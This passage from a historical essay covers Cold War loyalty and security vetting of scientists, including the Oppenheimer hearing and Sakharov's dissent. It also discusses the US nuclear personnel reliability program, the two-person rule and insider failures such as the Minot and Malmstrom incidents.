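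The Eisenhower figures are harder to use because his administration counted drinkers, petty criminals and suspected Communists together as security risks. Rackow found that only 429 of the 2,727 people who had left under the program by the end of 1953 had "subversive" information in their files, and the head of the Civil Service Commission could not tell Congress whether any of them was a Communist. The agencies' numbers also conflicted. The State Department counted 590 security risks, 11 of them subversive, while the Civil Service Commission counted 117, 43 of them subversive. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives a later official total of 8,008, including 5,912 people whose removal had nothing to do with loyalty.

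Risen writes that Truman's program never discovered a spy. Its defenders answered that it deterred subversives from applying. That is possible, but nobody can count how many spies, or how many capable people, stayed away.

### Condon, the California oath and Qian

Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos over its security rules, became director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, in 1945. He advised the Senate committee that drafted the Atomic Energy Act, and he campaigned for civilian control. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", based largely on his social contacts with foreign diplomats and left-wing acquaintances. The Commerce Department had just cleared him, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him again that summer. Truman appeared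 beside him at a scientific meeting in September.

Condon left for a research post at Corning Glass Works in 1951 and had to seek clearance again for the company's military work. He obtained it in July 1954, but the Secretary of the Navy suspended it in October. Condon resigned from the company, saying he would not go through an indefinite series of reviews. No one had shown that he had disclosed a secret. His case suggests that a determined opponent could prevail without winning a hearing, because each favorable ruling could lead to another investigation.

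In 1949 the Regents, the governing board of the University of California, required employees to swear an oath that they were not Communists. The university ran Los Alamos and the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley under government contracts, but the oath applied to its staff whether or not they did secret work. Many professors at first refused together, but most signed after the Regents threatened to dismiss them. In August 1950 the board voted 12 to 10 to dismiss the 31 faculty members who still refused.

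The university dismissed the professors for refusing to sign the oath and did not accuse them of being Communists. The physicist Gian Carlo Wick was among those dismissed. Other physicists, including Geoffrey Chew and Wolfgang Panofsky, left for other universities. In 1952 the state's supreme court ordered the university to take the dismissed professors back, ruling that state law already prescribed the loyalty oath for public employees. The episode came closer to a strike than anything that happened at the weapons laboratories. Berkeley lost much of its theoretical physics group, but weapons work continued.

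The government's treatment of Qian Xuesen had larger consequences. Qian was a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the war. In June 1950 FBI agents questioned him about gatherings in the 1930s that they believed were Communist Party meetings. He denied having been a member. The Army revoked his clearance, which kept him from much of his research, and he decided to return to China.

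Officials then stopped him from leaving. Customs agents seized his papers, immigration officers held him for about two weeks, and the government ordered his deportation but refused to let him go while his knowledge might still be useful to China. He spent five years under restrictions in Los Angeles. The United States released him in 1955 during talks with China over captured Americans. He went on to lead China's missile program, which tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

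Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy who had tried to keep Qian in the country, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The criticism is fair if Qian was loyal in 1950, as Kimball believed. Qian's later career is poor evidence of what he intended before the United States excluded and detained him, though an official who thought he was a Communist could cite it as proof of the danger. China would probably have built missiles without him, but more slowly. His case is a strong reason to take seriously Vannevar Bush's 1942 argument that a suspect scientist could be safer inside a project than outside it.

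### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use such a bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel would make the explosion larger, and the only limit on its size would be the difficulty of delivering the weapon.

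On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but no member endorsed developing it as a high priority. The members expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and objected that it could not be confined to military targets. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

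Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement. They called the weapon "an evil thing" and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a foreign test would probably be detectable without inspections.

The same report urged the commission to study increasing the production of bomb material and to intensify work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the advice was far from pacifist. The advisers had no power to stop work on the Super themselves and were also asking the government to choose. They wanted officials to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy, which would have opened the argument to people without clearances.

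Three of the five commissioners opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but the commission told Truman that the question was too large for it to settle, according to its memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the weapon would continue. Weeks later, the commission stopped *Scientific American* from printing parts of an article about the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and had 3,000 copies burned, although Bethe had used only published information.

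Bethe had declined to join the project but changed his mind after the Korean War began, partly because he thought others would build the bomb without him. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and the United States tested it in November 1952. By then the government had opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because Teller and his supporters thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. With two laboratories, a boycott at one would have been less effective. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advice had been basically correct.

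### The hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Investigators already had most of Borden's information, but Eisenhower ordered Oppenheimer cut off from secrets while officials looked into the charge. On 21 December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, told Oppenheimer that his clearance was suspended. Oppenheimer, by then only a consultant, could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

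Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy and was now the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the letter dealt with Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, his donations, and his conflicting accounts of a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviets. Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, both before and after Truman's decision, and of persuading other scientists not to work on it.

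A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Its members had spent a week beforehand reading the FBI's file. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they could not see much of the evidence, while the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could surprise witnesses with documents they had not read for years. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what it learned of his discussions with his lawyers.

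Robb drew damaging admissions from Oppenheimer, who said he had invented much of the story he told Army security officers in 1943 to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier, a teacher of French literature. Asked why, he said, "Because I was an idiot." When Robb pressed him on his claim that the advisory committee had opposed only a crash program, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he signed had opposed the program itself, according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

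Teller testified that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal. But he said he found many of Oppenheimer's actions confusing and "would feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". Asked about the clearance, he said that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. He was in effect treating bad advice as a security matter. Rabi thought the proceeding was unnecessary, because Oppenheimer was a consultant and the government could simply have stopped asking him for advice.

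The board voted 2 to 1 against Oppenheimer. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but they faulted his associations, his candor and his disregard for security rules. They did not find that he had urged other scientists to refuse work on the hydrogen bomb, but they called his conduct in the program disturbing, reasoning that more enthusiasm from him might have encouraged others to join. Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented.

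On 29 June the commission upheld the decision against Oppenheimer by 4 to 1, a day before his consulting contract expired. Strauss's majority opinion, which two other commissioners signed, cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his associations with Communists, but stated that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray agreed but gave his own reasons in a separate opinion. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented. Several hundred people at Los Alamos signed protests against the treatment of their former director, though they kept working. Some colleagues shunned Teller for years.

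### Security case or punishment?

The security case against Oppenheimer was real. He had lied to counterintelligence officers about an attempt at espionage, and he went on seeing Chevalier, whom he visited in Paris weeks before the suspension. Soviet spies had worked in his laboratory. The rule resolved doubt against the individual, so a board could have denied him a clearance on this evidence without considering the hydrogen bomb.

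The timing makes it hard to believe that this was the main reason. Groves knew most of the story when he cleared Oppenheimer during the war, and in 1947 the commission, which included Strauss, reviewed the FBI's file and let the clearance stand. The biggest changes since then were in Oppenheimer's position on nuclear policy, the political climate and the legal standard. Eisenhower's stricter test gave officials a lawful reason to reopen old cases, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists gave them a political one. Neither reason explains why they held a hearing over a consultant's clearance when they could have let his contract lapse.

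The charges and two members of the hearing board counted Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb against him. The commission's majority opinion said he had been entitled to his opinion, and this statement deserves some weight because two commissioners besides Strauss signed it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's Security Clearance* lists opposition to the bomb among the grounds for the ruling, which goes further than the majority opinion did. A cleared scientist in 1954 could reasonably have concluded that unwelcome advice might later be used in charges against him.

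Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the ruling in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. The commission had used a flawed process and violated its own regulations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). According to the Los Alamos account, her order also found that the case had more to do with discrediting Oppenheimer than with protecting secrets. Vacating the ruling did not establish what a fair board would have decided.

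The Supreme Court had overturned John Service's dismissal in 1957 on similar grounds, because the State Department had not followed its own rules. Handler argues that, through such cases, the purge led to lasting job protections for civil servants. Those protections came too late for most of the people who had resigned. The judges were also only enforcing procedures, and did not decide whether the government could punish someone for political views.

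### Did the purge silence dissent?

Storrs (2015), in *The Social Origins of the Second Red Scare in the United States*, concludes that the federal loyalty program was the main force behind the Red Scare and created a fear that constrained political discourse. The effect of this fear inside the weapons laboratories is harder to show. The designers kept working throughout, but most had also worked on weapons in 1945, before any of these rules existed. Many supported the hydrogen bomb after the Soviets tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War began. Their continued work may therefore reflect agreement as much as fear.

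The movement against nuclear testing is better evidence for the opposite view, that the purge failed to silence scientists, than their campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. That campaign is sometimes cited, but scientists won it in 1946, before Truman's loyalty order. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had been refused a passport by the State Department in 1952, organized a petition for a test ban. By January 1958, more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries had signed it. Pauling was a professor whose work did not depend on a clearance.

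Some cleared scientists also continued to argue for their views inside the government. Bethe and Rabi, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, advised Eisenhower's government in the later 1950s and supported limits on nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The weapons laboratories continued testing underground for nearly three decades.

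## Andrei Sakharov: from Soviet weapon designer to dissident

Andrei Sakharov was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later the country's best-known dissident. During his 18 years at the leading Soviet weapons laboratory, he came to believe that nuclear tests were killing people, and he argued against them inside the government. Unlike Oppenheimer, who faced charges over advice he gave in secret, Sakharov kept his access through years of unwelcome advice and lost it only after he published an essay abroad in 1968.

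### A closed city

The laboratory was in Sarov, about 500 kilometers from Moscow. Its best-known code name was Arzamas-16, and the physicists called it the Installation. In 1946 and 1947, Sakharov turned down two offers to leave pure physics, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a biography that quotes his memoirs at length. In 1948, officials assigned him, without asking him, to a group under his teacher, Igor Tamm, to study the hydrogen bomb. He moved to Arzamas-16 in March 1950.

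Barbed wire surrounded the town, and its residents had almost no contact with the outside world. Prisoners had built the plants, roads and houses, and until 1953 columns of them passed Sakharov's windows every morning with guard dogs behind them. The leading scientists lived very well. Sakharov had an enormous salary and half of a comfortable cottage. After the first hydrogen bomb test, in August 1953, he received a car, a country house and a seat in the Academy of Sciences at the age of 32. He was also assigned two armed KGB officers, officially his "secretaries", who lived next door. Their job was to protect him and prevent "undesirable contacts", as Wellerstein (2014) recounts in *Sakharov's turning point*.

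Officials also divided knowledge inside the project. Soviet spies had supplied American bomb designs, but Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his staff where the information came from. The historian David Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that many of them thought another Soviet team was working on the same problem. In 1948 one of the two hydrogen bomb groups saw the information Klaus Fuchs had passed from the West. Tamm's group did not, but it produced the design the Soviet Union tested first.

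The state demanded political loyalty from these scientists but made exceptions for people it needed. When a KGB general invited Sakharov to join the Communist Party in 1948, he refused, saying he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people, and faced no consequences. Yuli Khariton, who ran the laboratory, was Jewish and had studied in Cambridge. His mother lived in Jerusalem, and Lenin had exiled his father. A secret police official once told Khariton that many people had denounced him in letters, none of which the official believed.

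Khariton in turn protected others, including the physicist Lev Altshuler, who got into trouble for openly defending genetics, which the party then condemned. Khariton told Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who oversaw the project, that the laboratory needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether it really did, then left Altshuler alone. Vitaly Ginzburg was more dispensable, although his ideas had helped make the first hydrogen bomb practical. In *Bygone days* he recalled losing his place in fusion research around 1951 because officials had decided the work was too secret.

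According to Holloway, some scientists could quietly decline to join the project, though explaining why in public would have been dangerous. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists, left the committee in charge of the bomb after telling Stalin that Beria did not understand physics. He lost his institute in 1946 but was not imprisoned or killed.

### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

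Physicists have long told a story that their importance to the bomb protected all of Soviet physics. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had genetics condemned as false science. Officials then planned a national physics conference for March 1949. Critics called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealist", meaning that they conflicted with Marxist materialism. According to the story, Kurchatov warned Beria that the conference would harm work on the bomb, and Beria or Stalin called it off. Stalin supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

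The cancellation is well documented, but the reason for it is not. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, used the archives of the organizing committee, which met 41 times. He found no document that supports the story and no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. The party's Central Committee Secretariat postponed the meeting on 9 April without setting a new date. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so his influence was still uncertain. Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, arranged the postponement through quiet intrigue, but his evidence is also circumstantial.

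It is also unclear how much danger physics was in. The dispute grew out of a feud between physicists at Moscow University and those at the academy, and Ichikawa warns in *Soviet Physicists during the War* against exaggerating its ideological side. The draft resolution attacked prominent physicists, including Kapitsa and Lev Landau, but would not have banned any theory. The critics left people in the bomb project alone, which supports a weaker version of the story, that the bomb protected the people working on it.

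Other historians find the stronger version convincing. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s and so saved their field from the fate of biology. Holloway accepts the account of Kurchatov's intervention. Baxter (2009), in *We can always shoot them later*, a review of Ethan Pollock's later archival study, reports that Pollock also found no explicit reason for the cancellation. Baxter still thinks the motive is obvious, because the bomb required quantum physics.

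There is better evidence that physicists used this argument in 1952. That June a navy newspaper attacked "reactionary Einsteinism", and in December eleven physicists, including Sakharov, wrote to Beria that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. No purge followed, but Stalin died less than three months later, so it is hard to know how much the letter achieved.

### From the balance of power to fallout

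Sakharov built the hydrogen bomb willingly. He thought the Soviet Union needed to deter the United States and that the world would be safer if more than one country had nuclear weapons. He never renounced this reasoning, even in his memoirs. When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife about the dead leader's "humanity", a remark that soon embarrassed him. He later explained that he had put so much of himself into the work that he needed to believe in its purpose.

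A test in November 1955 began to change his mind. The bomb exploded with the force of 1.6 million tons of TNT. A layer of warm air bent the shock wave back toward the ground, making it stronger than the scientists had predicted. It killed a young soldier in a trench and a two-year-old girl in a shelter. Sakharov felt complicit in the deaths, though he did not hold himself personally responsible for them.

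At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast, hoping that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with a crude joke about an old man who prays for God to harden and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to the party and the military.

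This account comes from memoirs Sakharov wrote decades later. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Edward Geist wrote that the project's published documents gave him the impression that the memoirs were not always reliable. But others shared Sakharov's fears. In March 1954, Kurchatov and other senior scientists had warned the leadership that a nuclear war could end all life on Earth. Kurchatov seems to have been shaken by the 1955 test and afterward concentrated on peaceful fusion research.

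In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article attacking the American "clean bomb", a design meant to produce less fallout. Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, part of an online history by the American Institute of Physics. The explosion creates radioactive carbon, which spreads around the world and lasts for thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that even a tiny dose slightly raises a person's risk of illness or genetic damage, so a very small risk to billions of people over many generations adds up to thousands of deaths. Elsewhere he put the toll at 10,000 per megaton.

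Nobody could count these deaths directly, because they would be a tiny fraction of deaths from other causes. Sakharov did not think this reduced the responsibility for them. Khrushchev personally approved a popular version of the article in 1958, when the Soviet Union had just announced a halt to its own tests and was urging the Americans to stop theirs. It appeared in a magazine for foreign readers. Sakharov could publish this criticism because it helped Soviet diplomacy.

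### Three attempts to stop the tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that Soviet tests would resume. He had not invited discussion, but Sakharov handed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and would damage the disarmament talks.

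Khrushchev waited until dinner, then rebuked Sakharov in front of the guests for half an hour or more. According to Sakharov, he said, "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," and added that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Nobody else at the meeting openly objected.

Sakharov obeyed and directed work on the most powerful bomb ever exploded. It was designed for 100 megatons, but the version tested on 30 October had about half that power. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov reduced the power to limit the harm from fallout. Khrushchev gave the Indian prime minister a different reason that September, according to the Soviet record, *Memorandum conversation NS Khrushchev prime minister India Jawaharlal Nehru*. He said scientists had warned him about the blast wave from a 100-megaton explosion. Both accounts suggest that scientists could influence the size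 of a test even when they could not prevent it. At 6,600 deaths per megaton, a 50-megaton explosion would still cause about 330,000 deaths in the long run.

Sakharov kept his position after the quarrel. In March 1962 Khrushchev embraced him at the Kremlin and pinned on his third Hero of Socialist Labor medal, the last the law allowed him.

That year Sakharov tried to stop a test on technical grounds. Arzamas-16 and a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had designed very similar warheads, and both wanted to test them. Sakharov thought one test would be enough and the other would kill people for nothing. He failed to persuade Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, so he offered the head of Chelyabinsk-70 a deal in which Arzamas-16 would give up its test.

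Chelyabinsk-70 tested its device on 25 September. It worked as predicted but was somewhat heavier than the Arzamas-16 design, and the ministry went ahead with the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev but failed to stop it. Slavsky secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere again, and the bomb exploded on 27 September. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He called it the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once."

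This failure is more telling than the one in 1961. Khrushchev could plausibly claim to know more about diplomacy than a physicist, but the value of a duplicate test was a question for weapon designers. Sakharov was one of the best in the country and was offering to sacrifice his own laboratory's interest, but he had no authority to cancel the test.

Sakharov had more success in 1963. Talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. Viktor Adamsky, one of Sakharov's subordinates, suggested reviving an American proposal to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easier to detect and caused the most contamination. Adamsky drafted a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev proposed such a ban on 2 July, and the three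 powers signed the treaty on 5 August.

AIP may be too generous in crediting Sakharov with convincing the leadership. The proposal was originally American, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both governments more willing to compromise. But Sakharov and Adamsky had offered Khrushchev a way out of a deadlock, and he could accept that more easily than a demand to give up a planned test. Sakharov stayed at Arzamas-16 partly because he hoped his presence might again matter in a crisis.

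### The essay and its price

Sakharov was first punished over his politics rather than his weapons work. In 1967 he wrote to the new Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defense of imprisoned dissidents. Slavsky called him a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. His pay fell by nearly half and he lost his senior post at the laboratory, according to *Sakharov*, excerpts from his memoirs published in Time.

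The next year he wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, which warned of nuclear war and called for freedom of opinion, cooperation with the United States and a full exposure of Stalin's crimes. He made little effort to hide the essay. A secretary at Arzamas-16 typed the manuscript, and he read parts of it to Khariton, who was "petrified", according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty seven years ago*. A Dutch newspaper published it on 6 July 1968 and *The New York Times* on 22 July. Publishers printed more than 18 million copies around the world within about a year.

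Sakharov told Khariton the news at the laboratory, flew to Moscow that day, and never entered his office again. Slavsky summoned him in late July and complained that Sakharov had criticized privileges he himself enjoyed. A couple of weeks later, Khariton told him that Slavsky did not want him back, which Sakharov considered "tantamount to being fired". He returned to open research at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, where he had begun his career.

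Losing his clearance freed Sakharov to take up the defense of political prisoners. He helped found a human rights committee in 1970 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. His fame and honors gave him some protection for more than a decade, until he criticized the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980), from the underground dissident journal Chronicle of Current Events, reports that on 22 January 1980 police stopped the Academy of Sciences car taking him to work, and KGB officers got in and ordered the driver to the prosecutor's office. An official there read him a government decree. The authorities sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he remained until Mikhail Gorbachev released him in 1986.

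The decision to trust Sakharov looks sound as a safeguard against spying. He kept his promise to protect military secrets and wrote very little about classified work, even in his memoirs. But no one vetting him in 1948 could have known what he would think after 20 years of building bombs. Barring him from secret work also did nothing to stop him from speaking, and the state needed the police to silence him.

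### Why colleagues did not join him

Secrecy made it harder for Sakharov to find allies. In November 1961 he could not tell his dying father, also a physicist, that he was trying to stop nuclear tests. According to Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990), most foreign physicists had never heard of him before the essay appeared. When an American at a conference in Novosibirsk asked about him that year, the host, Andrei Budker, warned that the question might bring a visit from the KGB. Privately, Budker worried about Sakharov and discussed how to help him.

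The physicist Yuri Orlov described his own experience in *The Political Ideas of Soviet Scientists in the 1950s and 60s* (2008), a talk. He thought that under Stalin the KGB had forced perhaps 15 percent of scientists to write denunciations. In 1956, at a party meeting in their Moscow institute, he and a few colleagues called for democracy. They lost their jobs within a week, and every Communist at the institute had to condemn the speeches in writing to get a party card back. These punishments did not depend on clearances. Physicists elsewhere collected money for Orlov and his colleagues, but few followed their example.

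Many weapon designers also disagreed with Sakharov. He wrote that by 1962 he considered atmospheric testing a crime against humanity, but that his associates did not. Like Sakharov earlier, most Soviet weapon scientists built the bomb because the Americans already had it. Adamsky's memorandum shows that some worried about fallout, but this was far from refusing to work.

Physicists could act together on other subjects. In 1955 many of them, including leading members of the bomb project, joined a letter against Lysenko's influence that collected 297 signatures, and nobody punished them for it. In 1964 Sakharov, Tamm and the weapon designer Yakov Zeldovich urged the Academy of Sciences to reject one of Lysenko's allies, and 114 of the 137 members voting did so. At the academy they could speak at a meeting and vote on the decision, but they had no similar forum for deciding whether to test a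 bomb.

Sakharov's experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer could have done. Orlov lost his job over one speech, while Sakharov received a medal eight months after angering the head of government. His rank got his objections heard and gave the 1968 essay much of its force. Orlov recalled that Soviet scientists cared less about its contents than about the fact that Sakharov had written it. Yet none of the objections he made inside the weapons program stopped a planned test, and his colleagues never tried refusing together.

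## Nuclear reliability programs and the two-person rule

Sakharov could not stop the tests of bombs he had helped design. Once a weapon enters service, the people who guard, maintain and launch it are best placed to stop it. Since the 1960s, the US armed forces have run a personnel reliability program that screens and continuously monitors these people and removes those who show signs of unreliability. The forces also apply a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together on sensitive steps. Both measures are meant to prevent theft, accidents and unauthorized launches, but they also affect whether anyone would refuse a launch ordered by the president.

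### Screening

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022, contains the main rules now in force. It divides nuclear jobs into critical and controlled positions. People in critical positions include missile crews, bomber pilots, technicians who could secretly arm or disable a weapon, and staff who handle launch codes. People in controlled positions, such as crane operators and guards, can reach a weapon or control access to it but lack that technical knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit fall outside the program. The manual applies to civilians and contractors as well as troops. The Energy Department runs a similar program at its own weapons sites.

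A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information, and a controlled position requires Secret. Medical staff then read the candidate's health records. When the records are inadequate, a medical officer examines the candidate and arranges a mental health consultation if one seems necessary. The candidate also takes a drug test. The unit's certifying official, usually its commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person.

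Doctors advise the commander, who decides whether a candidate qualifies. The candidate must show emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty." A stable, loyal officer with moral doubts about the weapons could fail the last requirement.

Missile trainees may also have to promise explicitly that they will launch if ordered. Steve Jonak, a teacher whom the Air Force had removed from missile school about two weeks before the course ended, told The Kirkwood Call (2011), a school newspaper, that trainees spent their first days watching classified films of what nuclear weapons do. He said they then received a nearly blank form with one sentence, promising to launch a nuclear weapon on a valid order from the president.

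### Observation and removal

Colón-Francia and Fortner point out in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (2014) that the standards apply on and off duty. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. They must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), failing to report may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. A colleague may therefore have to report an officer who confides serious doubts about launching, which makes it risky for officers to find out who else shares their doubts.

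This system depends on colleagues reporting their concerns, and sometimes they do not. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, described several failures at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 a young Marine guard who was certified under the program killed himself on duty after weeks of disturbed behavior that his co-workers had not reported. A year later a submarine missile technician, who was also certified, shot three people dead and then himself, according to the official account. Navy investigators found that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

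A commander who receives worrying information about someone can immediately suspend them from nuclear duties. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) gives the example of suspected suicidal behavior, where the suspension lasts until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension can last three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year.

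Permanent removal, called decertification, requires written reasons and the approval of a more senior official. Commanders must decertify a person on certain grounds, including drug dealing, severe addiction and the loss of a security clearance. These mandatory grounds also include the commander's own "loss of confidence" in the person's reliability, which is much harder to contest. The Air Force's manual offers some protection by stating that decertification is not a punishment, forbidding commanders to use it merely to avoid risk, and letting the person ask for reconsideration.

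Abrams obtained the Defense Department's removal figures for every year from 1975 to 1990. The table gives every third year.

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

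The program shrank as the United States reduced its stockpile, closed storage sites and automated some of the guarding. Abrams attributed the lower removal rate mainly to the drug testing that the military introduced in 1981. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals over the whole period, and "poor attitude or lack of motivation" for 15 percent, or about 10,100 people.

The 1990 figure counts people whom commanders had caught and removed, many for reasons other than instability. It doesn't measure how many unreliable people remained, so it does not support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time.

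### Two people at every sensitive step

The two-person rule works only if each person could recognize when the other does something wrong. Under the Defense Department's manual, a person does not count as having access to a weapon if a certified person who could detect unauthorized actions is watching them. Commanders may not pair two people who hold only interim certification.

Launching land-based missiles requires more than one pair of officers. Two officers sit in each underground launch capsule. Abrams wrote that four officers in two capsules had to decide to launch before the missiles would fire, and that any other capsule could send a command to inhibit the launch. In 1991, controls at sea were looser, and a submarine's captain and several officers could physically fire its missiles without a code from outside.

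Requiring a second person reduces the risk of an unauthorized launch. Suppose each officer would launch without authority with probability 1 in 1,000, and the two decide independently. The chance that both would do so is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000.

The same pairing makes it more likely that someone will refuse an order. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but in a hypothetical case where each officer has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing a given order, the chance that at least one refuses is 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If commanders removed doubters until each officer's chance of refusing was 1 percent, the chance that at least one refuses would fall to 1.99 percent.

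One officer's refusal would probably not stop a launch, because the missile force has spare crews. A squadron of Minuteman missiles has five capsules, and any two can launch all of its missiles. If the crews who object only leave their keys unturned, at least four of the five capsules must contain a refuser to prevent the launch. When each officer has a 5 percent chance of refusing, this happens about once in 2,400 orders, and at 1 percent it happens about once in 1.3 million. Removing doubters so that each officer is five times less likely to refuse therefore makes a successful joint refusal more than 500 times less likely.

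### When people fail together

All of these results assume that people decide independently, which may be wrong for both refusals and unauthorized launches. An order to attack without any visible crisis could make many officers hesitate at once, while shared training could make nearly all of them comply. If an officer who wanted to launch without authority could persuade a partner one time in ten, the pair would launch once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation.

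Insiders are the main danger in nuclear security. Bunn and Sagan found in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The two-person rule offers little protection if a thief has recruited the second guard.

People can also fail together without conspiring. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mounted six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads on a B-52 bomber, believing that the warheads were dummies. The bomber flew them to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several teams should have caught the mistake, but each relied on the others or skipped its own check. The Air Force later decertified 65 airmen. Adding another team with the same habits would have helped much less than multiplying the teams' error rates suggests.

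In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about it but not reported it. Investigators partly blamed commanders who treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion. Such pressure affects both members of a pair, and here it also kept officers from reporting the cheating as they were required to.

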